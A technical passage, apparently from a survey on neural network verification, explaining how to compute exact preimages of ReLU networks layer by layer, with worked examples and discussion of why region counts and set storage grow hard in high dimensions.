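The number of inequalities stays the same, whatever the shape of $W$. Some of them may become redundant or contradict each other, and a contradiction means the preimage is empty. For example, the last layer of the small network always produces $y_2 = -y_1$. If we require $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \ge 1$, substitution gives $v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$ and $v_2 - v_1 \ge 1$, which cannot both hold.

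Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, use a more laborious method. They keep the outputs as symbols and solve $Wx = y - b$ for $x$ by Gaussian elimination, assuming that square weight matrices are invertible and introducing free variables when a layer has more inputs than outputs. They then solve the resulting inequalities by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by combining every lower bound on it with every upper bound. Five lower bounds and five upper bounds produce 25 new inequalities, many of them redundant, and the worst-case running time of the whole method is doubly exponential.

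Substitution avoids this because it eliminates no variables. Finding inequalities for the image of a polyhedron generally requires eliminating the input variables, unless the weight matrix is invertible. For sets stored as inequalities, a single affine step is therefore easier to compute backwards than forwards.

### Going back through a ReLU layer

A ReLU layer is not affine, but it becomes affine once we fix which neurons are on. Let $\nu$ be a vector with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and let $D_\nu$ be the diagonal matrix with $\nu$ on its diagonal. Wherever the inputs $z$ have this pattern, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = D_\nu z$. The preimage is then a union over all patterns:

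$$\mathrm{ReLU}^{-1}(\{y : Cy \le d\}) = \bigcup_{\nu \in \{0,1\}^n} \{z : C D_\nu z \le d,\ \ z_i > 0 \text{ if } \nu_i = 1,\ \ z_i \le 0 \text{ if } \nu_i = 0\}.$$

Matoba and Fleuret write $z_i \ge 0$ for the neurons that are on. That gives the same union, but neighbouring pieces overlap where some $z_i$ is zero.

Multiplying by $D_\nu$ sets the columns of $C$ for off neurons to zero. An off neuron outputs zero, so its input only has to be zero or negative, and the piece extends to infinity in the negative direction. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) describes this as an invariance of the layer. With two neurons, the preimage of the point $(2, 3)$ is that point alone, the preimage of $(2, 0)$ is a half-line, and the preimage of $(0, 0)$ is a quarter of the plane.

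Forets and Schilling illustrate the step with the infinite strip from the first section, $0 \le -0.46y_1 + 0.32y_2 \le 1$. Its four patterns happen to have four different outcomes:

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Strip condition under this pattern | Resulting piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $0 \le -0.46z_1 + 0.32z_2 \le 1$ | the part of the strip with $z_1 > 0$ |
| off | on | $0 \le 0.32z_2 \le 1$ | $z_1 \le 0$ and $0 < z_2 \le 3.125$ |
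| on | off | $0 \le -0.46z_1 \le 1$ | empty, because $z_1 > 0$ |
| off | off | $0 \le 0 \le 1$ | the whole quadrant $z_1 \le 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ |

### Discarding empty pieces and reaching the inputs

A linear programming solver can test whether a piece is empty by either finding a point that satisfies all the inequalities or proving that none exists. The algorithm drops the empty pieces, pulls each remaining piece back through the affine map before the ReLUs, and moves on to the previous layer. When it reaches the inputs, it intersects each piece with the input domain, such as pixel values between 0 and 1.

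Removing empty pieces early matters because the number of pieces can multiply at every layer. In experiments with many neurons per layer, Forets and Schilling noticed that most pieces were empty. An implementation can avoid listing all $2^n$ patterns by fixing one neuron at a time and stopping as soon as the inequalities so far have no common solution, which rules out every pattern that shares those choices.

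The exact preimage is always a finite union of polyhedra. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states the underlying theorem that the values satisfying all of a ReLU network's constraints form a union of polyhedra, one for each activation pattern. Most verification work relies on this theorem without stating it.

### The small network in full

We can now compute the preimage of $y_1 \ge y_2$ for the network from Gopinath and colleagues, meaning every input at which class 1 wins or ties. The output condition has $C = (-1 \;\; 1)$ and $d = 0$. Going back through the last layer gives

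$$CW_3 = (-1 \;\; 1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (-2 \;\; 2),$$

so the condition on the second hidden layer is $-2v_1 + 2v_2 \le 0$, or $v_2 \le v_1$.

Let $s_1 = 0.5p - 0.2q$ and $s_2 = -0.5p + 0.1q$ be the inputs to the two ReLUs of that layer. The ReLU step produces four pieces, and the affine step rewrites each in terms of $p$ and $q$.

| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Conditions on $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Conditions on $p$ and $q$ |
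|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $s_1 > 0$, $s_2 > 0$, $s_2 \le s_1$ | $0.3q \le p < 0.2q$ |
| on | off | $s_1 > 0$, $s_2 \le 0$ | $p > 0.4q$, $p \ge 0.2q$ |
| off | on | $s_1 \le 0$, $s_2 > 0$, $s_2 \le 0$ | empty |
| off | off | $s_1 \le 0$, $s_2 \le 0$ | $0.2q \le p \le 0.4q$ |

The piece with both neurons on is the one from the previous section that no input reaches, because it requires negative $p$ and $q$.

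Without the constraints $p \ge 0$ and $q \ge 0$, the linear program has solutions such as $p = -1$, $q = -4$, so we keep the piece. The final answer is still correct, because we split the piece into four at the next ReLU step and find that all four are empty. But we solve four unnecessary linear programs here, and would solve up to $2^n$ for a layer of $n$ neurons.

The two remaining pieces fit together. For non-negative $p$ and $q$, one covers $p > 0.4q$ and the other covers $0.2q \le p \le 0.4q$. Their union is $p \ge 0.2q$, or

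$$q \le 5p.$$

Merging them means that the next step has to split one polyhedron instead of two. The inputs to the first two ReLUs are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, so that step gives:

| $p$ | $q$ | The condition $q \le 5p$ becomes | Resulting piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 + x_2 \le 5(x_1 - x_2)$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, $x_2 \le \tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ |
| on | off | $0 \le 5(x_1 - x_2)$ | $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ |
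| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | empty, because $q$ is on |
| off | off | $0 \le 0$ | $x_1 \le x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ |

In the first row, $x_1 + x_2 \le 5x_1 - 5x_2$ simplifies to $6x_2 \le 4x_1$. The requirement $x_1 > x_2$ then follows from the other two inequalities, so we can leave it out. The piece with $p$ on and $q$ off is the wedge that Gopinath and colleagues derive as a sufficient condition for class 1. Together with the piece where both neurons are off, it fills the half-plane $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The complete preimage is

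$$\{x_1 + x_2 \le 0\} \ \cup\ \{x_1 + x_2 > 0,\ x_2 \le \tfrac{2}{3}x_1\}.$$

This set is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave it. The points $(-1, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ both belong to it, but their midpoint $(1, 1.5)$ does not. Running the network confirms this. At $(-1, 1)$, every neuron is off and both scores are 0. At $(3, 2)$, $p = 1$ and $q = 5$, so both second-layer neurons are off and both scores are again 0. At the midpoint, $p = 0$ and $q = 2.5$, so $v_2 = 0.25$ and class 2 has the higher score.

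### What happens to ties

Those two endpoints are ties, and ties make up a large part of this preimage. If we require class 1 to win outright, the output condition is $y_1 > y_2$. When $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both off, this becomes $0 < 0$, which is false, so the piece $0.2q \le p \le 0.4q$ disappears. The hidden condition shrinks to $p > 0.4q$, as in the previous section's table.

That table gave the matching inputs in two cases, depending on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. The two cases combine into a single pair of inequalities:

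$$x_1 > x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 3x_1 > 7x_2.$$

If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 > x_2$, then $x_2$ is negative, so $3x_1 > 3x_2 > 7x_2$. If $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $3x_1 > 7x_2$, then $x_1$ must be positive and larger than $x_2$. The set of outright wins is therefore the convex cone where both $x_1 > x_2$ and $3x_1 > 7x_2$ hold, even though the set of wins and ties is not convex.

The inputs that this change removes form two regions. In one, $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, so $p$ and $q$ are both zero and the network outputs zero for both classes. The other is the wedge $\tfrac{3}{7}x_1 \le x_2 \le \tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ with $x_1 > 0$, where the first layer is active but the second is entirely off. The network has no constants, so every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, and we can compare them by angle. Class 1 wins over 158.2 degrees, class 2 over 101.3 degrees, and the two classes tie over the remaining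 100.5 degrees.

Scores are less likely to tie over whole regions in a trained network with constants in its last layer. If every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero, the scores equal those constants, and two trained constants will almost never be identical.

### Settling a query from the preimage

With the preimage in hand, we can answer queries without going back to the network. Take the box $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$, $-0.5 \le x_2 \le 0.3$, and ask whether class 2 ever wins outright there. Class 2 wins exactly on the complement of the preimage, which is

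$$x_1 + x_2 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 3x_2 - 2x_1 > 0.$$

The largest value of $3x_2 - 2x_1$ on the box is $3(0.3) - 2(0.5) = -0.1$. Since this is negative, no input in the box is assigned to class 2.

However, class 1 does not always win. At the corner $(0.5, 0.3)$, $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, so $s_1 = -0.06$ and $s_2 = -0.02$, and the result is a tie. If we extend the box to $x_2 = 0.4$, class 2 wins at the corner $(0.5, 0.4)$, where the scores are $-0.04$ and $0.04$.

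If a single polyhedron in the preimage contains all the corners of a box, the whole box is in the preimage, because a polyhedron is convex. Checking the corners can fail when they lie in different polyhedra, as the line from $(-1, 1)$ to $(3, 2)$ shows. Intersecting the box with the preimage of the forbidden outputs, as above, avoids this problem.

### An example with constants and a bounded domain

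Forets and Schilling apply their algorithm to a network of the same size whose layers do have constants:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.30x_1 + 0.53x_2 + 0.43), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.77x_1 + 0.42x_2 - 0.42)$$

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.17h_1 - 0.07h_2 - 0.01), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.71h_1 - 0.06h_2 + 0.49)$$

$$y_1 = 0.35g_1 + 0.17g_2 + 0.03, \qquad y_2 = -0.04g_1 + 0.08g_2 + 0.17$$

The inputs lie in the unit square, and the goal is to find the preimage of $y_1 \le y_2$, where class 2 wins or ties. This condition has $C = (1 \;\; -1)$ and $d = 0$. The right-hand side becomes $d - Cb = -(0.03 - 0.17) = 0.14$, so the condition on the second hidden layer is $0.39g_1 + 0.09g_2 \le 0.14$.

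We would have to consider sixteen activation patterns over the whole plane, but the input domain rules out most of them. On the unit square, the input to $h_1$ is at least $0.43$, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and $0.77$. The input to $g_1$ is therefore at least $0.0731 - 0.0539 - 0.01 = 0.0092$, and a similar calculation gives at least $0.749$ for $g_2$. So $h_1$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are always on, and only $h_2$ can switch.

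With $g_1$ and $g_2$ on, the condition on the first hidden layer is $0.1302h_1 - 0.0327h_2 \le 0.0998$. Splitting on $h_2$ gives two pieces:

- If $h_2$ is off, the condition on the inputs is $0.30x_1 + 0.53x_2 \le 0.3365$.
- If $h_2$ is on, it is approximately $0.0139x_1 + 0.0553x_2 \le 0.0301$.

The class boundary is a bent line that starts at about $(0, 0.63)$, turns at $(0.29, 0.47)$ and leaves the square at $(1, 0.29)$. Points below it belong to class 2. The bend points into the class 2 region, so the preimage is again not convex.

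The work needed for an exact calculation thus depends heavily on how many neurons can switch over the domain. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for recurrent networks, which feed a hidden state back in at each time step. It represents exact sets as hybrid zonotopes, which use binary variables to combine many pieces in one description. The complexity of that description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs.

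### Finding the same set region by region

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) also computes an exact preimage, but without going through the layers separately. It starts in one affine region of the input space and moves to neighbouring regions until it has covered them all. Within each region the network is a single affine map, so RPM uses the affine formula to pull the output set back in one step, then keeps the part that lies inside the region.

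On the small network, this method would visit six regions, four of which belong to the preimage of $y_1 \ge y_2$. It never reaches activations that no input produces, because it starts from real inputs. But it has to visit regions irrelevant to the chosen outputs, and it yields no conditions on the hidden layers. An analyst would need the layer-by-layer version to learn that the rest of the network depends only on whether $q \le 5p$.

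### Convolutions, max pooling and residual blocks

Matoba and Fleuret first put the network into a standard form. Dropout is inactive after training, and batch normalisation then applies a fixed scaling and shift to each value, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Images are flattened into vectors, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector with 3,072 entries.

A convolution is then an affine layer whose matrix repeats the same few weights. For instance, sliding the filter $(1, -1)$ along three inputs computes

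$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 - x_2 \\ x_2 - x_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ordinary affine formula applies to it without change.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. For two values, $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, and writing the extra $b$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$ passes everything through a ReLU layer. A window of four values needs three such comparisons. Sometimes it is simpler to compute the preimage of the maximum directly. If the largest of four values must be at most 5, the preimage is one polyhedron in which all four are at most 5. If the largest must be at least 5, the preimage is a union of four polyhedra, one for each value that could be at least 5.

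Leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope, require changing only the diagonal matrix. Its entries for neurons with negative inputs become the slope instead of 0. The outputs of these neurons still depend on their inputs, so the output condition continues to restrict those inputs.

A residual block adds its own input to its result, computing $z \mapsto W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2 + z$. One can't pull a set back through $W_2$ and then through the ReLUs, because the output also depends on the $z$ that bypasses them. Matoba and Fleuret treat the whole block as one module. With constants included, their formula for a given pattern $\nu$ is

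$$C(W_2 D_\nu W_1 + I)z \le d - C(W_2 D_\nu b_1 + b_2),$$

together with the sign conditions on $W_1 z + b_1$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. As before, the preimage is the union over all patterns.

We can check this on a block with one neuron. Let $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -2$ with no constants, so that the block computes $z - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = -|z|$. The preimage of $y \ge -1$ should then be the interval $[-1, 1]$. Written as $Cy \le d$, the output condition has $C = -1$ and $d = 1$. With the neuron on, $W_2 D_\nu W_1 + I = -1$ and the condition becomes $z \le 1$, which gives $0 < z \le 1$. With it off, the condition becomes $-z \le 1$, which gives $-1 \le z \le 0$. The union is $[-1, 1]$, as expected.

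Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh do not fit this scheme because their pieces would have curved boundaries. According to *BernBRS* (2026), exact backward analysis is still largely restricted to piecewise-affine networks, where it relies on exhaustive techniques such as RPM's marching or enumerating activation regions.

### Where the method comes from

The idea predates the widespread use of ReLUs. In the 1990s, rule-extraction researchers wanted to turn trained networks into rules people could read. *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (Maire, 1999) treated this as an inversion problem and solved it by pulling unions of polyhedra back through the layers. Networks then mostly used sigmoids, so the method replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise-affine approximation. The extracted rules could match the network as closely as the user wanted.

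Few people working on verification seem to have noticed Maire's work. Matoba and Fleuret published their layer formulas in 2020 without citing it. Two years later, Nancy and colleagues found only two earlier papers on the subject, neither of them Maire's. Forets and Schilling brought the older work back to attention in 2023. They suggest that it was overlooked because it dealt with approximated sigmoids, and piecewise-affine activations only became common later. They also filled a small technical gap, because the earlier methods assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations, or activation functions that reach every value, which excludes the ReLU.

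Forets and Schilling simplified the activation step as well. Maire's version takes the region for each pattern, computes its image, intersects that image with the target set and then computes the preimage of the intersection. This is wasteful when all $n$ neurons are off. The image is then just the origin, and describing a single point takes at least $n + 1$ inequalities, but the answer is either the entire region, which takes $n$ inequalities, or the empty set. Forets and Schilling instead test whether the origin is in the target set. For every other pattern, they compute the preimage of the target set first and then intersect it with the region. This can also be faster because some ways of storing sets have a structure that makes preimages easy to compute, and intersecting first may destroy it.

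The second rule is correct because the layer computes exactly $D_\nu z$ inside the region, so a point there belongs to the preimage if and only if $D_\nu z$ is in the target set. They justify the rule by treating these patterns as injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. But a pattern with one neuron on and another off isn't injective, because it maps every value of the off neuron's input to zero.

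### Common errors

It is easy to leave out the sign conditions for neurons that are off by mistake. In the strip example, the pattern with $z_1$ off and $z_2$ on gave $0 < z_2 \le 3.125$ and $z_1 \le 0$. Without $z_1 \le 0$, the piece would include $(10, 1)$. The ReLUs leave that point unchanged, and $-0.46(10) + 0.32(1) = -4.28$ is far outside the strip.

Omitting the constraint that hidden activations cannot be negative doesn't change the final input set, but it makes the hidden sets harder to interpret. In the small network, the condition on $p$ and $q$ defines a non-convex set without this constraint, but simplifies to the single inequality $q \le 5p$ when it is included.

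The complement of the preimage of $y_1 \ge y_2$ is the preimage of $y_2 > y_1$, which excludes ties. Confusing it with the preimage of $y_2 \ge y_1$, which includes them, would misclassify more than a quarter of all directions in the small network. How the deployed program breaks ties also matters. Many implementations return the first of the tied classes, so they label an input as class 1 exactly when $y_1 \ge y_2$.

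Linear programming solvers work with $\ge$ rather than $>$, which causes a related problem. If we replace every strict inequality in the small network with a non-strict one and merge nothing, we get sixteen pieces. All sixteen contain the origin, so the emptiness test discards none. Nine are only half-lines or single points, and four of the other seven are the same quadrant. With strict inequalities, we get only four non-empty pieces, which don't overlap.

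A common remedy is to use the solver to look for a point that satisfies every inequality by a margin, and to drop any piece without one. This can also remove valid solutions. The residual block that computes $-|z|$ outputs at least 0 only at $z = 0$, so its preimage for $y \ge 0$ is a single point, which this test would discard. It is better to keep such pieces in a safety proof.

Redundant inequalities leave the answer correct, but they accumulate because each ReLU layer adds one sign condition per neuron. In the small network, the piece where $p$, $q$ and $v_1$ are on and $v_2$ is off has four sign conditions and one output condition, but $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $3x_1 > 7x_2$ imply the other three. For one advisory of a collision-avoidance network with five layers of 25 neurons, each piece would have $4 + 125 = 129$ inequalities in only three variables.

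An inequality is redundant if the maximum of its left side, subject to all the others, does not exceed its right side. Checking this takes one linear program per inequality for every piece, so it is worth removing redundant inequalities after each layer, before the next ReLU step copies them into many new pieces.

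## Storing the sets: why high-dimensional preimages grow out of hand

A piece with 129 inequalities in three variables takes up about four kilobytes, so no single piece is hard to store. The difficulties come from the number of pieces, their shape, and the computation needed to work with them. These difficulties have different causes. For instance, leaky ReLUs can keep preimages bounded, but they produce just as many pieces as ordinary ReLUs.

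### How many pieces one layer can produce

One backward step through a layer of 50 neurons can produce $2^{50}$ pieces, or about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. Storing only their activation patterns, at 50 bits each, would take about 7 petabytes. Forets and Schilling say that over $k$ layers of width $n$, the number of pieces grows on the order of $b^{kn}$, where $b$ is the number of affine pieces in the activation function. For a ReLU, $b$ is 2. For a function that clamps its input to a fixed range, $b$ is 3, so one layer of 50 such neurons could produce about $7 \times 10^{23}$ pieces.

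Even a simple target set can come close to this bound. Suppose the outputs $y$ of a 50-neuron ReLU layer must satisfy the single inequality $c \cdot y < 0$, where 25 of the coefficients are positive and 25 are negative. A pattern gives an empty piece exactly when every neuron that is on has a positive coefficient, because the sum then can't fall below zero. There are $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) such patterns. The other $2^{50} - 2^{25}$ patterns give non-empty pieces.

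Merging pieces, which worked well in the small network, helps less with 50 neurons. Let $N$ be the neurons with negative coefficients and $P$ those with positive ones. The preimage is the union, over all subsets $S$ of $N$, of the sets

$$\Big\{z : \sum_{i \in S} |c_i|\, z_i > \sum_{j \in P} c_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)\Big\}.$$

Each of these sets is convex, so about 34 million polyhedra are enough instead of $10^{15}$. But writing one of them without the ReLUs requires a separate inequality for every subset of $P$, or about 34 million inequalities per polyhedron, so the total length of the description hardly changes.

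We can avoid the long list of inequalities by adding variables. If we replace each $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$ with a new variable $t_j$, where $t_j \ge 0$ and $t_j \ge z_j$, each polyhedron needs only 51 inequalities. However, eliminating the new variables produces the long list again.

### Why trained networks have fewer regions

The bound counts patterns that could occur, and most of them don't. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane in the input space, so counting that layer's patterns means counting the regions that the hyperplanes cut out. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the classical formula for $m$ hyperplanes in general position in $n$ dimensions:

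$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}.$$

The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so at most 2,369,936 of the $2^{50}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. That is fewer than one in 400 million.

Deeper layers are harder to count because their boundaries bend wherever they cross the boundary of an earlier neuron. Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average for networks with random weights and biases. In a large enough cube, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

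$$\frac{(T \cdot \text{number of neurons})^{d}}{d!},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and does not exceed the number of neurons, and $T$ depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The depth does not appear. To create many more regions, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off over and over across the input space, which requires either very large gradients or very well-coordinated ones.

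The theorem does not guarantee that $T$ stays small during training, so the evidence for that comes from experiments. Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little over 20 epochs. It also stayed low when they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task where more regions should help.

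Later counts on larger networks agree. *SyReNN*, by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, describes a tool that finds every affine piece of a network on a two-dimensional slice of its input space. The table compares the tool's counts with Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb.

| Network | Neurons | Inputs | Pieces on the slice | Half the square of the neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, eight slices | 300 | 5 | 30,769–38,965 | 45,000 | about 0.1 s |
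| MNIST, fully connected | 210 | 784 | 7,852 | 22,050 | 0.07 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 784 | 460,236 | 1,296,050 | 1.8 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,000 | 784 | 665,990 | 4,500,000 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 784 | 430,502 | 6,494,408 | 4.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 410 | 3,072 | 37,682 | 84,050 | 0.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,810 | 3,072 | 1,523,301 | 1,638,050 | 4.7 s |
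| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,000 | 3,072 | 295,888 | 4,500,000 | 1.9 s |

Every count is below the rule of thumb. Some gap is to be expected, because the slices are bounded and the rule covers an infinite plane. The times for the image networks come from a version that uses a graphics card.

Dathathri and colleagues hoped the sets would be simple, and these results support that hope better than the paper they cited about shallow networks. But the reduction in regions comes largely from having few inputs. With five inputs and 300 neurons, the rule gives $300^5/5!$, or about 20 billion regions, compared with a worst case of $2^{300}$. With 784 inputs and 210 neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is $2^{210}$ per unit of volume, which is no better than counting every pattern.

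A backward computation also benefits much less than a forward one. Between two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the formula has $m = n = 50$ and the sum is exactly $2^{50}$. Every pattern occurs for some vector in the 50-dimensional space, although the network's five actual inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of these patterns. This helps explain why Forets and Schilling found most of their pieces empty.

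If the inputs follow a known distribution, an analyst could keep only the likely patterns. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes a procedure that collects high-probability patterns layer by layer. This list is much shorter, but a safety proof also needs the improbable patterns.

### Predicting the count

In general, there is no quick way to tell before starting an exact computation whether the result will fit in memory. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network has more than one region. Under standard assumptions, no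 polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the count to within an exponential factor.

For one hidden layer, the hardness result is compatible with the formula above because the formula assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position, as random ones almost surely are, while a hardness proof can use hyperplanes that meet in special ways. The formula is usually reliable for an ordinary trained layer. Deeper networks have no comparable formula, only averages and upper bounds.

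The answer also depends on how a region is defined, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. They give a network with two inputs and six ReLUs that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven activation patterns, but two of them occur only on lines, so only five regions have any area. The function has three affine formulas, but one of them, $-y$, applies on a non-convex region, so it takes four convex polygons to cover the plane with a single formula on each.

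The inputs where this function is at least 0 make up five of the seven activation regions, but they are also the union of two half-planes, $x \le 0$ and $y \le 0$. A program that stores this preimage as one polyhedron per activation pattern therefore uses five polyhedra when two would be enough. Stargalla and colleagues list a 2026 algorithm by Lezeau and colleagues that returns whole connected regions, each as an explicit union of polyhedra.

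### One layer is easy to invert, several are not

Preimages are hard to handle even when the target is a single output vector. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, studied how to recover the short code that a generator network turns into a larger output, such as an image.

For one layer $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + b)$, this is a linear program. With $w_i$ for row $i$ of $W$, the constraints are

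$$w_i \cdot z + b_i = x_i \ \text{ if } x_i > 0, \qquad w_i \cdot z + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ if } x_i = 0.$$

The known output fixes the activation pattern, so the preimage is a single convex piece. The difficulty starts at the next layer back, where the target is the whole solution set of this program instead of a single point. Different points in that set can require different activation patterns.

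A two-layer example from Lei and colleagues shows the result. Take

$$G(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 2z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3z_1 + z_2)\big)$$

and look for the inputs with $G(z) = 1$. Both $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ qualify, but at their midpoint $(0, 2)$ the output is $4 - 2 = 2$. If both inner neurons are on, the condition becomes $z_2 = 1 + 2z_1$. If only the first is on, it becomes $z_1 + 2z_2 = 1$. The preimage of this one number is therefore two infinite rays that meet at $(-0.2, 0.6)$.

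Finding any point in such a preimage can also be hard. Lei and colleagues prove this using 3SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". They encode true as $1$ and false as $-1$, and use one hidden neuron per clause, with weight $-1$ for a plain variable, weight $1$ for a negated one, and a constant of $-2$. When all three parts of the clause are false, the neuron outputs $3 - 2 = 1$. Otherwise its input is at most $1 - 2 = -1$ and it outputs $0$. The network sums these neurons, so its output is the number of clauses that fail. Finding an input of $1$s and $-1$s that gives output $0$ therefore solves the 3SAT problem, so finding such an input is NP-hard even for a two-layer network.

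With real-valued inputs, one could get around this by choosing values between $-1$ and $1$. Lei and colleagues therefore add layers that clamp each of the $k$ inputs to that range, and a second output that sums the absolute values of the clamped values. Requiring this output to equal $k$ forces every clamped value to be exactly $-1$ or $1$. This construction uses four layers, but Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is already hard with one hidden layer.

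### Narrowing and widening layers

The width of each layer also affects the shape of the preimage. If an affine layer goes from $N$ values to a smaller number $M$, its input can change in at least $N - M$ independent directions without changing its output. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network goes from 50 values to 5, so the preimage of even a tiny box of scores is unbounded in at least 45 independent directions. Each inequality also grows from 5 coefficients to 50.

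ReLUs that are off also make preimages unbounded, as the previous section showed. Leaky ReLUs don't, so a bounded set has a bounded preimage if the weight matrix loses no information either. That preimage can still consist of $2^n$ pieces for a layer of $n$ neurons.

A layer that widens from $N$ values to $M$ has the opposite effect. Its affine part can reach only an $N$-dimensional flat in the $M$-dimensional space, so most target vectors have no preimage. For those, Nancy and colleagues suggest moving to the closest output that has one. Taking a target set back through the layer requires intersecting it with the flat, and many of the pieces from the later layers miss the flat entirely. In ACAS Xu this happens at the first layer, where a set in 50 dimensions becomes a set in five.

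Widening the layers can even make the preimage a single point. Lei and colleagues show that this happens with high probability when the weights are random and each layer has at least 2.1 times as many neurons as the one before. About half of the neurons are then on, and each of those gives a linear equation, so there are more equations than unknowns. They tested networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs. Their method recovered the input in every run with up to 109 input neurons, where the hidden layer is about 2.3 times as wide as the input. Gradient descent, which searches for the input in small steps, failed completely from 60 input neurons onwards.

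A generator with random weights is impossible to invert if even one hidden layer is too small, according to *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020). Classifiers and controllers generally end in a narrow layer, and the analyst wants the preimage of a region of scores instead of one vector. The positive results on inverting generators therefore don't carry over to them.

### Facets and vertices

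We can describe a bounded polytope by its inequalities or by its vertices, but neither description is always short. The cube $-1 \le x_i \le 1$ in $n$ dimensions needs only $2n$ inequalities but has $2^n$ vertices. The cross-polytope $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n| \le 1$, which is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, has only $2n$ vertices but needs $2^n$ inequalities, one for each choice of signs.

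Both shapes are common in robustness questions. If each pixel of an image may change by a small amount, the allowed images form a cube. If the total change is limited, they form a cross-polytope. For an MNIST image, describing the cube takes 1,568 inequalities or about $10^{236}$ vertices.

Inequalities suit the backward direction. Passing 129 of them back through a 25-by-25 weight matrix takes about 80,000 multiplications, which is far less than a millisecond. Removing redundant inequalities afterwards is much slower because it takes one linear program per inequality. A million pieces with 129 inequalities each would need 129 million linear programs, or about 36 hours at a millisecond per program.

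Sets stored as inequalities are slow to push forwards through a network. Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur timed the projection needed to push one such polygon through the first layer of an ACAS Xu network. It took over 0.1 seconds, so doing the same for about 30,000 pieces would take almost an hour. SyReNN, which uses vertices instead, analysed the entire slice in 0.1 seconds.

Rounding errors are another problem when sets are stored as inequalities. A tiny error in a boundary's slope displaces the boundary more the further one moves along it, whereas an error in a vertex moves that vertex only slightly. Sotoudeh and colleagues found that slope errors compound from layer to layer until the result is useless. These errors are a problem for backward analysis because its unbounded pieces extend far from where the inequalities are accurate.

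The exact volume would show what share of inputs leads to an output, but it is hard to compute from either description. One method cuts the polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. Cutting an $n$-dimensional cube according to the order of its coordinates gives $n!$ simplices, which is 6 in three dimensions but over 3.6 million in ten. Estimating the share by running the network on random inputs is much easier, but it doesn't prove the result.

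### Other ways to store a set

One could store the vertices and facets together, with a record of which vertex lies on which facet. This makes it easy to cut a polytope with a hyperplane, but the record for a 50-dimensional cube would have $100 \times 2^{50}$ entries. Also storing all the faces in between takes even more space, since an $n$-cube has $3^n$ faces, counting the cube itself. Sotoudeh and colleagues tried to extend SyReNN to higher dimensions by tracking every face, and found the overhead too large.

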